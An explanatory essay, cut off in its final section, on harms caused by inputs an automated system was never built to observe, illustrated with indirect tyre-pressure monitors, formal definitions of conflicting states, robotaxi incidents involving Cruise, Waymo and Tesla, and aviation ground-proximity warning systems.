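# Failures caused by signals a deployed system was never built to observe

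## What it means for a system to be unable to observe something

An automated system acts on the data it receives. A cruise control uses the car's speed and the speed the driver set, and a chatbot uses the text it is given and what it learned in training. Designers choose those data in advance and sometimes leave out a fact that the right decision depends on. The system can then cause harm even when every sensor works, the software meets its specification and nobody makes an operating error. This differs from a broken sensor or a misinterpreted reading because the system had no input for the missing fact. Air accident investigators, medical device regulators and machine-learning researchers all encounter this problem, usually under different names.

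A car's tyre-pressure warning light is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Some cars have a pressure sensor in each wheel. A cheaper design, the "indirect" monitor, has no pressure sensor at all. It borrows the wheel-speed sensors of the anti-lock brakes, since a soft tyre has a slightly smaller radius and so turns slightly faster. The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined both designs when it first required such monitors. In NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Tire Pressure Monitoring Systems; Controls and Displays* (2002), the agency gave the quantity that most indirect monitors of the time computed:

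(right front + left rear) − (left front + right rear), divided by the average wheel speed.

If that ratio is too far from zero, the light comes on. The ratio compares diagonally opposite wheels because the outside wheels turn faster than the inside ones in a bend, and the front wheels follow a different path from the rear. A simpler comparison would set off false alarms in bends.

If all four tyres lose a quarter of their pressure together, all four wheels speed up by the same amount, the diagonals stay equal, and the light stays off. Two soft tyres on one axle, or on one side of the car, also cancel out, because each diagonal includes one of them. The agency's test centre tried four indirect monitors and found that none could detect any of these cases, though they could detect two soft tyres on the same diagonal. Such cases are not unusual. Tyres leak about 1 psi a month on their own, and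 Consumers Union, a US consumer group, told the agency that, based on its own leakage tests, all four tyres on a car would likely lose pressure at a similar rate.

The *input channel* is all the data that reach a system, or one of its components, when it makes a decision. For this tyre-pressure monitor, those data are the four wheel speeds. Air pressure is the *missing signal*, a quantity that matters to the decision but by design never reaches the system. The difference in wheel speeds is a *proxy*, a measured quantity used in place of the one that matters. A car on four soft tyres gives the same readings as a car on four good tyres going very slightly faster. These two situations form a *conflicting pair* because the readings are identical but only the first driver needs a warning. The *blind spot* is the set of all situations in which the missing signal leaves the system with conflicting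 pairs. For this monitor, it includes equal pressure loss in all four tyres, across an axle or along one side.

A court later vacated the 2002 rule, which had let carmakers keep using such monitors for a few years. NHTSA's 2005 replacement under the same title requires a monitor that detects low pressure in one or more tyres, up to all four.

### The exact definition

Write $x$ for a state of the world, $\Omega(x)$ for the input the system receives in that state, and $C(x)$ for the set of actions that would be acceptable there. Two states $x$ and $x'$ are a conflicting pair when

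$$\Omega(x) = \Omega(x') \quad \text{and} \quad C(x) \cap C(x') = \emptyset.$$

They look the same to the system, and no single action is acceptable in both.

The condition on actions matters as much as the condition on inputs. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) describes a toy world with a treasure behind one door and a tiger behind another. Labels outside identify the rooms, but both rooms are dark inside. Once inside, an agent that uses only its latest observation cannot tell which room it is in. This does no harm in this world, because the best policy based on the latest observation does as well as the best one based on the whole history. Every system ignores countless differences between situations, and most of them are harmless in the same way.

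*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that a rule that always picks an acceptable action exists exactly when, for every input, all the states that could produce that input share at least one acceptable action. If such a rule exists, the action it picks for an input must be acceptable in every state that could produce that input, so those states share that action. Conversely, if the states behind each input share an acceptable action, the rule can pick that action. The theorem also covers failures that comparing states in pairs can miss. Suppose three states produce the same input and their acceptable actions are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Each pair of states shares an action, but no action is acceptable in all three, so every fixed rule fails in at least one of them.

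In reinforcement learning, where software agents are trained by reward, an older term for different states looking the same to the agent is *perceptual aliasing*. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) cites Whitehead and Ballard's 1991 work for it. The term "blind spot", in roughly the sense used here, comes from *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018). Its example is a car trained in a simulator that has no emergency vehicles. The car has no feature for "ambulance", so on a real road a street with one looks like a street without one, and the car confidently drives on when it should pull over. The paper defines an input as a blind spot if the agent's learned action is unacceptable in at least one real state that produces that input. Whether an input is a blind spot therefore depends on what the agent has learned. The definition used here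 depends only on the inputs and the task, so it identifies the errors that no amount of relearning would remove.

### A controller that loses a sensor

The smallest complete example comes from Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*. A vehicle controller has two hazard sensors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each reading 0 or 1, and three possible actions. Every combination of readings is equally likely, and each action has a score, higher being better:

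| State ($x_1x_2$) | Brake | Steer | Continue | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Brake |
| 01 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Steer |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Continue |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Continue |

With both sensors, the controller always picks the best action. Without $x_2$, it receives the same input, $x_1 = 0$, in states 00 and 01. The best action is braking in one and steering in the other, so the two states are a conflicting pair. States 10 and 11 also become indistinguishable, but this is harmless because the best action in both is to continue.

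The controller still has one action that scores clearly best on average for each reading of $x_1$. When $x_1$ = 0, the scores averaged over the two states it can no longer tell apart are 2 for brake, 1 for steer and 0 for continue, so it brakes. When $x_1$ = 1, the averages are 0, 0 and 4, so it continues. Braking is the wrong choice in state 01, which occurs a quarter of the time, because it scores 0 and steering would have scored 2.

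In Simas's terms, the reduced controller is *decisive*, meaning that it has a unique best choice for every reading, but it does not *preserve* the original decisions. From outside, an operator sees only the decisiveness. A confidence figure on the display would not help the operator tell 00 from 01, because the controller would have to compute that figure from $x_1$ too, and it would be the same in both states. In effect, the controller behaves as though $x_2$ were always 0. According to *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021), an outside observer can infer this from behaviour. For instance, an agent that does not observe colour may act as if the colour were green.

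The example also shows how to test whether a system can do without a signal. The test is to look for two possible states that agree on every remaining input but call for different actions. Finding one such pair shows that the system needs the signal. Showing that the signal can be removed is harder, because it requires ruling out every such pair. Simas proved that when a compact program computes the scores, checking even a single deletion is coNP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. Checking particular systems can be much easier if their structure is known.

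Passing tests are weak evidence that a blind spot is absent. Simas took a frozen decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 distinct held-out inputs, eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction. Over all $4^{16}$ combinations that the interface would accept, at least fifteen were needed. For each of the four extra blocks, some pair of inputs differs only in that block but gets different predictions. Some of those inputs do not look much like handwriting, so a reviewer might reasonably exclude them, but this assumes the system will not meet them in use, which needs its own evidence. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found the same asymmetry in human feedback. One report of an unacceptable action proves that an input is a blind spot by their definition, but any number of approvals may only mean that the dangerous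 state behind that input has not come up yet.

### Why more data or a larger model does not help

Suppose an engineer notices the wrong braking and tries to correct it with more training. The training log contains only $x_1$. Among the examples with $x_1$ = 0, about half are labeled "brake" and half "steer". A million more examples will only make the estimate of that proportion more precise.

A larger model does not solve this problem. It can represent more complicated functions of its input, but $x_1$ has only two values, so with three actions there are only nine possible rules, and a lookup table can represent any of them. Each rule gives a single answer when $x_1 = 0$, so it is wrong in at least one of the states 00 and 01. Real systems have far richer inputs, which makes the problem harder to see, but any function of the input still gives the same output for two states that produce the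 same input.

Randomising does not solve this problem. If $k$ states look the same to the system and no action is right in more than one of them, a randomised policy is right with probability at most $1/k$ in the worst case (Heng's bound). Splitting the work among several models does not help if they only exchange messages with each other, because those messages are computed from the inputs they already had.

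Heng also tested this on a frontier language model. In 40 tasks, three teams committed, reverted and re-applied changes to one shared setting, and the model had to name the version currently in force. With the last event hidden, three possible histories had identical logs but different correct answers. The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the event, but only 12 to 17, depending on the set-up, when it could not. No variant with longer reasoning, reviewer roles or majority votes did significantly better than the one-in-three chance rate. Adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40, so the model was clearly capable of the task.

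### The inequality

The general statement concerns *risk*, the loss a policy incurs on average. Let $R^*(S)$ be the lowest risk that any policy can reach with observations $S$. Suppose poorer observations $S'$ can come from $S$ by some lossy process, such as dropping a sensor, cropping an image or adding noise. Then

$$R^*(S') \ge R^*(S).$$

If $S'$ is a degraded version of the observations $S$, the lowest risk achievable with $S'$ is never below the lowest achievable with $S$. A system that observes $S$ can degrade its observations in the same way, follow any policy designed for $S'$, and get the same risk. It may also be able to achieve a lower risk by using the full observations.

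This is the easy direction of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, who worked out in the early 1950s when one experiment is at least as informative as another for every decision problem. Lucien Le Cam's work of 1964 extends the comparison to sequences of decisions. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, used both to prove a version for robot policies. Any policy $\pi'$ that runs on a robot's actual sensors, including one fine-tuned on any quantity of data from those sensors, satisfies

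$$R(\pi') \ge R^*(S') \ge R^*(S),$$

where $S$ is the set of observations the model was built to use. The right-hand inequality is strict exactly when no optimal policy for $S$ can be carried out with $S'$.

Simas's controller shows both the strict case and the equal one. Its average score is 3.5 with both sensors, 3 with $x_1$ alone, 2 with $x_2$ alone, and 2 with no sensors, when it always continues. If risk is the shortfall from 3.5, the four risks are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. A signal's contribution therefore depends on what else is in the channel. Having $x_2$ alone is no better than having no sensors, but removing $x_2$ from the full controller lowers the score by half a point.

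The inequality ranks two sets of observations only when one is a degraded version of the other, so neither a slow, detailed camera nor a fast, coarse one is always better. It also applies only to the best achievable policy, so a particular trained model may use an extra input poorly and do worse with it.

### When the missing fact can be recovered

A signal missing from the input channel does not always create a blind spot. If one cautious action is acceptable in every state the system cannot tell apart, the system can take that action. Otherwise, it has to get the missing information another way.

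A system can sometimes infer a signal it does not observe from a correlated input. If the controller only ever met states 00 and 11, either sensor alone would be enough, because each would reveal the other. Huang and colleagues note that a model can often infer depth from a single camera image, but that nothing in the image reveals cross-traffic outside the frame. Such inferences are vulnerable because the correlation depends on the operating conditions. Simas describes an interlock that keeps a commanded mode and a confirmed mode in agreement, so that one reading can stand for both as long as the interlock holds. The indirect tyre monitor also depends on operating conditions, and works while one tyre leaks and the other three do not.

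A system can also get the fact from memory. The agent in the dark room knows whether it is with the tiger if it remembers the label on the door. According to *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026), McCallum was already building memory to separate hidden states in 1994. But memory helps only if the system could observe the distinction earlier and its memory kept it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) includes a theorem on the second condition: if a policy's memory merges two histories that call for opposite confident bets, the policy must err on at least one of them. The tyre monitor fails the first condition. If all four tyres leak at the same rate, the ratio stays at zero, so even a complete record of it would not reveal the leak.

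The remaining option is to get a new observation by asking a person, querying a database or calling a tool. Heng proved that such queries help exactly when they can split the look-alike states into groups that each share an acceptable action. Separating $k$ states with entirely different requirements takes an answer of at least $\log_2 k$ bits, rounded up. But the system has to decide when to ask using only its existing inputs. The reduced controller therefore cannot ask only in state 01; it has to ask every time $x_1$ = 0, including all the times when braking was right. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which inputs are likely blind spots, so that an agent could call for help there. They assumed that blind spots correlate with something the agent does observe, such as the size or colour of a vehicle.

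Because of these exceptions, you can't tell from a list of sensors how much a system has lost. Simas's full controller has eight sensors. Removing six of them together affects no score, while removing $x_2$ alone spoils a quarter of the decisions. NHTSA considered a hybrid tyre monitor that would measure pressure on only two diagonally opposite wheels, leaving the other two pressures unmeasured. It reasoned that this would still overcome the blind spot of the indirect design, because any combination of soft tyres would either include a wheel with a sensor or upset the wheel-speed ratio.

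Cropping the camera image affected two driving models very differently, and part of the apparent loss came from how one of them was trained. Huang and colleagues cropped images to 60% of their width and height, fine-tuned both models on the cropped view, and compared the improvement on turns with what the same fine-tuning achieved on full images. TCP fell short by only 1.3% of that improvement, while ReCogDrive fell short by 43%. However, ReCogDrive's vision encoder had been frozen during training. When the encoder was free to adapt, the shortfall dropped to about 20%, with an uncertainty range that included zero. A harsher crop, to 30%, left a shortfall of 77% even with the encoder free to adapt.

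Whether a missing view appears to matter also depends on how it is tested. On a full-size van, Huang and colleagues blacked out the two side views of a driving model built for three cameras. While a human drove, they compared the model's planned positions in the turn with the van's actual path. The median gap was 0.77 metres without the side views and 0.73 with them, so by this measure the side views appeared to matter little. When the model steered with all three views, it completed the 143-metre route in all five trips. Without the side views, it drifted out of its lane on the straight in both trips, and the safety driver took over before the van had gone 50 metres.

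## Telling a missing signal from other causes of failure

Huang and colleagues knew what their van had lost because they had blacked out the side cameras themselves. After a real crash, a reviewer has to work out the cause from records, which tend to contain phrases like "failed to detect". That phrase can mean that a sensor broke, that the software misinterpreted good data, or that the system never had a sensor pointed at the hazard, and each of these problems needs a different repair.

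A missing signal has three main rivals as an explanation. In a *sensor fault*, a signal that the system was built to receive arrives wrong, late or not at all. With a *misread signal*, the information reaches the system, which interprets it wrongly. Under unfamiliar conditions the information also arrives, but neither the training examples nor the designers' rules covered anything like it. A reviewer can separate these by asking six questions in order:

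1. Which fact separated this case from the safe ones? It should be a fact about the world at the time, such as "a person is under the car", and the reviewer should be able to describe a safe case that matches in other respects.
2. Did anything measure that fact? Instruments that serve some other function count too.
3. Did the measurement reach the component that made the decision? If it stopped somewhere else, that component had a missing signal even though the system as a whole had the information.
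4. Was it correct on arrival? If a signal that the component was built to receive came in wrong or late, or never came, the failure is a sensor fault.
5. Could any rule using the actual inputs have chosen well? This includes rules that use memory and rules that always take a cautious action. If there is such a rule, the cause is a misread signal or unfamiliar conditions. If there is none, the signal is missing.
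6. Would the missing fact have arrived in time to help? If not, a sensor for it would have changed nothing, and the system needed a slower or more cautious way of operating.

The crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road is a clear case of a misread signal rather than a missing one. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings, reports that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, then detected her repeatedly. The software first classified her as a vehicle and did not recognize that she was moving. It used nearness to a crosswalk to classify pedestrians, and she was not near one.

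### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise commissioned an investigation, and the engineering firm Exponent wrote the technical analysis. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from both parts of the resulting report. The car made two bad decisions that had different causes.

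The first failure was that the car did not brake sooner. The software had tracked the pedestrian for about 36 seconds, but stopped tracking her two seconds before impact. She entered the car's lane about 0.8 seconds before impact, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking at that moment would have prevented the collision, but the car sped up slightly instead. The existing inputs were therefore enough for a workable rule, and no signal was missing. The cause seems better described as unfamiliar conditions than as an ordinary misreading, because the software had followed the same person without trouble until another vehicle hit her.

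The second bad decision was to move again, and how to classify it depends on which part of the car the reviewer examines. The collision detection system chose what to do after a crash, and it relied on lidar tracking. Exponent's findings, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024), describe the pedestrian as mostly hidden from the lidar just before impact, with only a raised leg in view. The tracking data put her beside the car when she was in front of it, so the system recorded a side impact and chose to pull over. But a wide-angle camera on the car's left side had her feet and lower legs in view from the collision until the final stop.

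| Part of the car | What it had to go on | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar tracking | Almost no view of a person that close to the bumper | Missing signal |
| Collision detection | A position for the pedestrian, but the wrong one | Sensor fault |
| The whole car | Camera images of her legs | Misread signal |

All three rows are correct, and they suggest different repairs. Starting with the whole system makes sense because, if the information is already on board, the easiest repair may be to send it to the right component. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so "sensor fault" in the second row means only that an incorrect signal arrived. Koopman classifies the case under "functional insufficiencies", a term from a road-vehicle safety standard for designs that work as built but still aren't good enough. The term covers both missing and misread signals, so a reviewer still has to determine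 which one occurred.

The car's diagnostics were misleading as well. The car stopped dragging the pedestrian after 20 feet, when it could have continued for up to 100, because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. According to the investigators' report, as quoted by The Autopian, the diagnostics attributed the difference to a failed wheel-speed sensor. The sensor was working, and the wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg. Sorting incidents by fault code would have misclassified this one as a sensor failure.

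Cruise wrote in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a software update alone would have kept the car stationary. The new software might stay put in more cases without being any better at telling a trapped pedestrian from a side impact, so this doesn't show that the old inputs were enough to distinguish them. If staying put briefly is acceptable after any collision, the two situations never required different actions. Koopman thinks a brief wait for a remote operator is justified, even though it holds up traffic. He also suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets may have pushed the design away from waiting.

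If the car had waited, information from remote staff would also have arrived in time. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one of them reported seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood. But the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, so by then it was already dragging her.

The public record doesn't explain why the camera's view of her legs had no effect on the decision. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them, and much of Exponent's analysis is redacted. NHTSA also left the question unresolved when it closed its investigation, on the grounds that the recall addressed the behavior after a collision and that Cruise had ceased operations (*Automated Driving System*, 2025).

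### The cat under the Waymo car

On October 27, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in San Francisco pulled away from the curb and killed a cat that was underneath it. Mission Local (2025) reported from security footage that the cat had been there for about 25 seconds. In The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), a Waymo spokeswoman confirmed that the cars have no sensors in their undercarriage.

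When the car pulled away, the cat beneath it was a much clearer case of a missing signal than anything in the Cruise crash. Sensors that don't cover the space under the car give the same readings whether or not a cat is there. The car should wait if there is a cat and leave if there isn't, and never leaving the curb isn't an acceptable compromise. An under-car sensor, which the cat's owner later suggested, would have had 25 seconds to detect the cat.

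The answer is less clear if the reviewer considers everything that reached the car before that instant. Witnesses told Mission Local that the cat sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds before going under it. A system that kept a record of an animal disappearing beneath the bumper could have waited or requested help. Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, blamed the lack of such a memory, saying that autonomous vehicles "don't have a memory." That is too sweeping, since the Cruise car tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute. The important issue is how the software treats an object it can no longer detect.

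There was also an indirect cue in the woman who crouched by the front of the car and tried to coax the cat out. The car left once she had moved out of its path. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automotive technology, told The New York Times that the software probably could not infer that someone peering under a car might signal a problem. The woman was an *independent channel*, a source of information about the situation that does not pass through the system's own inputs, but she had no quick way to pass on what she knew. A bystander's only official option was to scan a QR code on the car, which leads to a web page with contact details.

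Waymo's first statement mentioned "a nearby cat", and its spokeswoman's account of the car's own video matched the security footage, so the car's cameras probably recorded the animal. It is not publicly known whether the software detected it. If it did, the car lost information it once had, and better memory might have prevented the failure. If it did not, the car had no usable record of the cat, and better software could have found it only if the images were good enough.

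An incident database won't settle whether a signal was missing. OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025) attributes a cat's death to a system that "failed to detect the cat under the vehicle". That description would also fit a car with a working under-body camera and faulty software.

Waymo's spokeswoman pointed out that human drivers can't see the road beneath them either. That may affect how much blame the company deserves, but the signal is missing in both cases.

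### School buses and smoke

Waymo's trouble with school buses looks quite different, because the signals involved are meant to be seen from outside the bus. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo said it had finished a software update for the problem by November 17, 2025, and a recall followed in December. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation covering 2,895 cars because reports of cars passing stopped buses had continued, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Most of the reported incidents came after the update.

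A problem that persists after a software fix may come from an incomplete fix rather than a missing sensor. In one of the Austin incidents, the car stopped behind the bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out. Because the car did stop, it probably wasn't missing a signal. The operator may have been, if the video feed left out the stop arm, but if the arm was visible on the screen, the operator made an ordinary mistake. The published account doesn't say which happened, so a reviewer would want to see what was on that screen.

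Zoox, another robotaxi company, issued a recall in July 2026 that is harder to classify. Campbell (2026), in *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*, describes the cars as possibly "confused" by smoke, which could have several causes. Smoke can hide what is behind it, which would be a missing signal if no other sensor on the car can detect objects through it. Software can mistake a harmless plume for a solid object, or a dangerous plume for a harmless one, and either would be a misreading. Or the training data may have contained very little smoke. The software recall doesn't show which of these was the cause, for the same reason as at Cruise.

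### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

The US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), centers on Tesla's decision to remove radar. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that the system did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as the last investigative step before the agency decides what to do. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

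Suppose glare hides a stopped car completely. The camera image is then the same whether or not the car is there, so it contains no signal of the car. Slowing down and handing control to the driver would still be acceptable in both situations, as long as the system detects early enough that its view is impaired. The alleged defect is a failure to detect that impairment. A washed-out image differs from a clear one, so in many cases some rule could probably detect the impairment from the image itself.

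By Tesla's own analysis, an updated version of its visibility detector might have affected three of the nine crashes. If so, the camera data in those three probably contained enough to prompt a warning, and the older software misread it. It is unclear whether the signal was missing in the other six, because a different rule might have helped even if this update would not have.

Tesla has also described a "direct photon-counting" method that it says eliminates the camera's problem with glare. The name suggests that the software works from the camera's raw light measurements. If that is right, the camera was already recording useful information, but earlier processing discarded it before it reached the part of the system that makes decisions.

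Radar is a stronger candidate for a missing signal than most because Tesla used to fit it to its cars, so it is clearly feasible. It might have revealed a vehicle ahead that glare or dust hid from the cameras, but there is no public information on whether it would have done so in these nine crashes. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it connects to the company's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but the document itself would be much better evidence.

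The same letter contains two requests that any reviewer could use. The first is for Tesla to identify any reduced-visibility conditions that "the system cannot recognize". The second is for how long the system takes to recognize an obscured view after it appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the handover. These times matter because a correct warning does not help if it comes too late for the driver to act. Tesla's answers were due by August 12, 2026, and could establish which class of failure at least some of the crashes belong to.

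### Is every failure a lack of information?

A skeptic can object that "missing signal" might describe every mistake, since any wrong decision would have gone better with an extra input stating the right answer. By this reasoning, the Uber car was missing the information that the object ahead was a pedestrian, and Cruise's software the information that pulling over was a bad idea.

The reply is that the label applies only when a feasible signal would have separated the conflicting pair. If $x$ and $x'$ are that pair, a candidate signal $Z$ has to satisfy

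$$Z(x) \neq Z(x'),$$

and somebody has to be able to measure it before the decision. This rules out anything the system could have worked out for itself, because whatever it computes from identical inputs is identical too. If the radar and lidar data were enough to identify the Uber victim as a pedestrian, then "this is a pedestrian" was a conclusion that the software failed to draw, and calling it a missing input would be wrong.

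Requiring the signal to be feasible also excludes facts nobody could have measured. For example, nothing on the Cruise car could have measured what the other driver was about to do. When no obtainable signal would have helped, the failure comes from acting under uncertainty, and the sensible responses are to slow down or keep the system out of such situations.

The definition has a weak point in practice. Two camera recordings of the same street never match pixel for pixel, so a defender could say that the inputs always differ and no signal is ever missing. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the differences are related to the missing fact. A passing cloud changes the images from a parked Waymo car, but the change gives no information about what is under the floor. This is a matter of degree for gradual effects like thickening fog, and reasonable reviewers will sometimes disagree. "Feasible"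 is also partly a judgment about cost. Despite these limits, the category excludes many failures, including the Uber crash and probably most of the school bus incidents.

### Hindsight

Hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known, distorts answers to the first question most. A reviewer who knows the outcome picks the decisive fact out of thousands, and a sensor for it then looks like an obvious omission.

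The people who built the system can make the opposite error. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used phrases like "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such a crash. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman objects that Exponent's account keeps changing its standard of comparison, treating the car as a superhuman driver when it speeds toward a crosswalk it expects to be clear and as an immature robot when it loses track of someone a few feet away. Investigators could avoid this by picking one standard before reading the timeline.

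It is more useful to ask whether methods available beforehand would have found the problem. After the crash, Cruise searched its historical driving data, ran simulations, and in about three weeks estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet driving a million miles a month, that would mean one every 10 to 100 months on average, which is rare but conceivable. But the engineers by then knew what to look for, so their result is good evidence that the problem could have been found and much weaker evidence that anyone would have thought to look for it.

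A partial remedy is to describe the missing fact in words a designer could have written in advance. "A pedestrian thrown across from the next lane by another car" fits only one crash, whereas "something alive under the car before it moves" covers both the Cruise pedestrian and the cat. The second is also an ordinary thing to ask about for any vehicle.

Another test is to have a colleague review the case without knowing the outcome. The colleague gets the system's inputs up to the moment of decision, mixed in with recordings from uneventful trips, and has to say which ones called for a different action. If the colleague can pick out the dangerous case, the inputs probably contained what the system needed. If not, the colleague tries again with the proposed signal added. A signal that still doesn't help, or that makes many of the safe trips look dangerous too, is a poor candidate for the missing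 one.

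## Missing signals in aviation accident records

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. After the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots of nearby ground. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system so that airlines could learn of each other's near misses.

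Aviation records are useful for studying missing signals because investigators can often reconstruct what each warning system received and when. In road crashes like Cruise's, much of that information stays with the company.

### Two kinds of record and how to search them

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents in the United States. Its final reports describe the aircraft's equipment, the recorded data and any tests, then give an analysis, a probable cause and recommendations. For the midair collision over Washington in January 2025, the NTSB (2026) published more than 19,000 pages of evidence. The equipment description is often the most useful part for a reviewer because it covers what the aircraft lacked as well as what it carried.

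NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew about things that went wrong or nearly did. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. Each record has the reporter's account and some coded fields, such as the phase of flight, but NASA does not check whether the account is correct.

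An accident report examines one event in depth, after harm has occurred. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects a huge number of less detailed accounts, mostly of events that ended safely. Reporters can describe only what they noticed, and may not know which inputs a warning system uses.

Neither database has a category for missing signals, so a reviewer has to search for phrases that tend to accompany them. In accident reports, these include "operated as designed", "did not generate", "inhibit" and "nor was it required to be". Each appears in the NTSB's reports on the Washington collision or the 2026 collision at LaGuardia. "Operated as designed" makes a sensor fault less likely, while "nor was it required to be" usually follows the name of equipment that would have supplied another signal. The reviewer can then list the inputs of the system that gave no alert and check whether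 the investigators tested it with the missing input added.

In ASRS, it makes more sense to search for accounts of surprise, such as pilots writing that they got no warning or that the other aircraft never appeared on the display. The reviewer can group these accounts by equipment and phase of flight, then compare each group with the manufacturer's description of what the equipment receives. A cluster of similar accounts is a reason to investigate, but even one good account can reveal a conflicting pair that nobody had considered.

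### Ground-proximity warning and the mountain ahead

After the TWA crash, the FAA ordered the use of the ground-proximity warning system, developed by the engineer Don Bateman and his colleagues. Its main input came from a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface directly below the aircraft. The system combined this height with the rate of descent, the position of the landing gear and flaps, and any deviation below the radio beam that guides a landing. It sounded an alarm if, for example, the ground was coming up too fast.

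An alarm based on the radio altimeter works well over ground that rises gradually, because the height below the aircraft shrinks before the aircraft reaches the high ground, but it works badly in front of a steep slope. Suppose an airliner flies level at 250 knots, about 420 feet per second, over a flat valley with a steep ridge one nautical mile ahead. The ridge is 14 seconds away, but the radio altimeter gives the same steady reading as it would if the valley stayed flat. The pilots need to climb at once if the ridge is there and do nothing if it is not, so the two situations are a conflicting pair. A more sensitive alarm would not help, because the ridge has not yet affected the readings.

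The early system could also miss dangerous descents near airports. Every landing brings an aircraft close to the ground, so the designers suppressed most alarms once the crew had lowered the gear and flaps. The system had no data on runway locations, so an aircraft set up for landing and descending steadily toward ground with no runway could get no warning at all.

In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 turned off its route near Cali, Colombia, after its crew selected the wrong radio beacon in the flight computer. The aircraft descended among mountains in the dark. The ground-proximity alarm sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The pilots applied full power and pulled up, but did not retract the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that reduce lift. The warning came so late that this omission may have removed any remaining chance of clearing the terrain. The crash killed 159 of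 the 163 people on board.

By then Bateman's team was close to a solution, which arrived in 1996. The enhanced system takes the aircraft's position from its navigation equipment and looks up the terrain ahead in a stored digital map, some of it based on Soviet military charts that went on sale after the Cold War. It can warn of a mountain up to about a minute before a predicted impact. It also stores the locations of runways, so it can warn of a descent toward a place that has none. Because mountains do not move, the database can supply the missing signal without a new forward-facing sensor, as long as the map and the aircraft's position are correct. In 2000 the FAA required such systems on turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats, with a 2005 deadline for existing aircraft.

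By a widely quoted count, before the original warning system was introduced, about 3.5 fatal crashes a year involved a working large passenger aircraft flying into the ground under control. The figure fell to about two a year in the mid-1970s. These crashes became rarer still after the terrain database was introduced, but satellite navigation, moving-map displays and better approach procedures spread over the same years, so it would be wrong to credit the database with the whole improvement.

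Some later crashes happened even though the aircraft could detect terrain and warn the crew. In 2010, an Airblue Airbus flew into hills near Islamabad, killing all 152 people on board, while its system repeatedly warned of terrain. In 2012, the crew of a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia switched off the terrain warning, apparently thinking it was faulty, and hit a mountain. All 45 people on board died.

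### MCAS and the sensor on the other side

A critical function on the Boeing 737 MAX lacked a signal that was already available on the aircraft. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, and they tend to push the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is high. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter the tendency.

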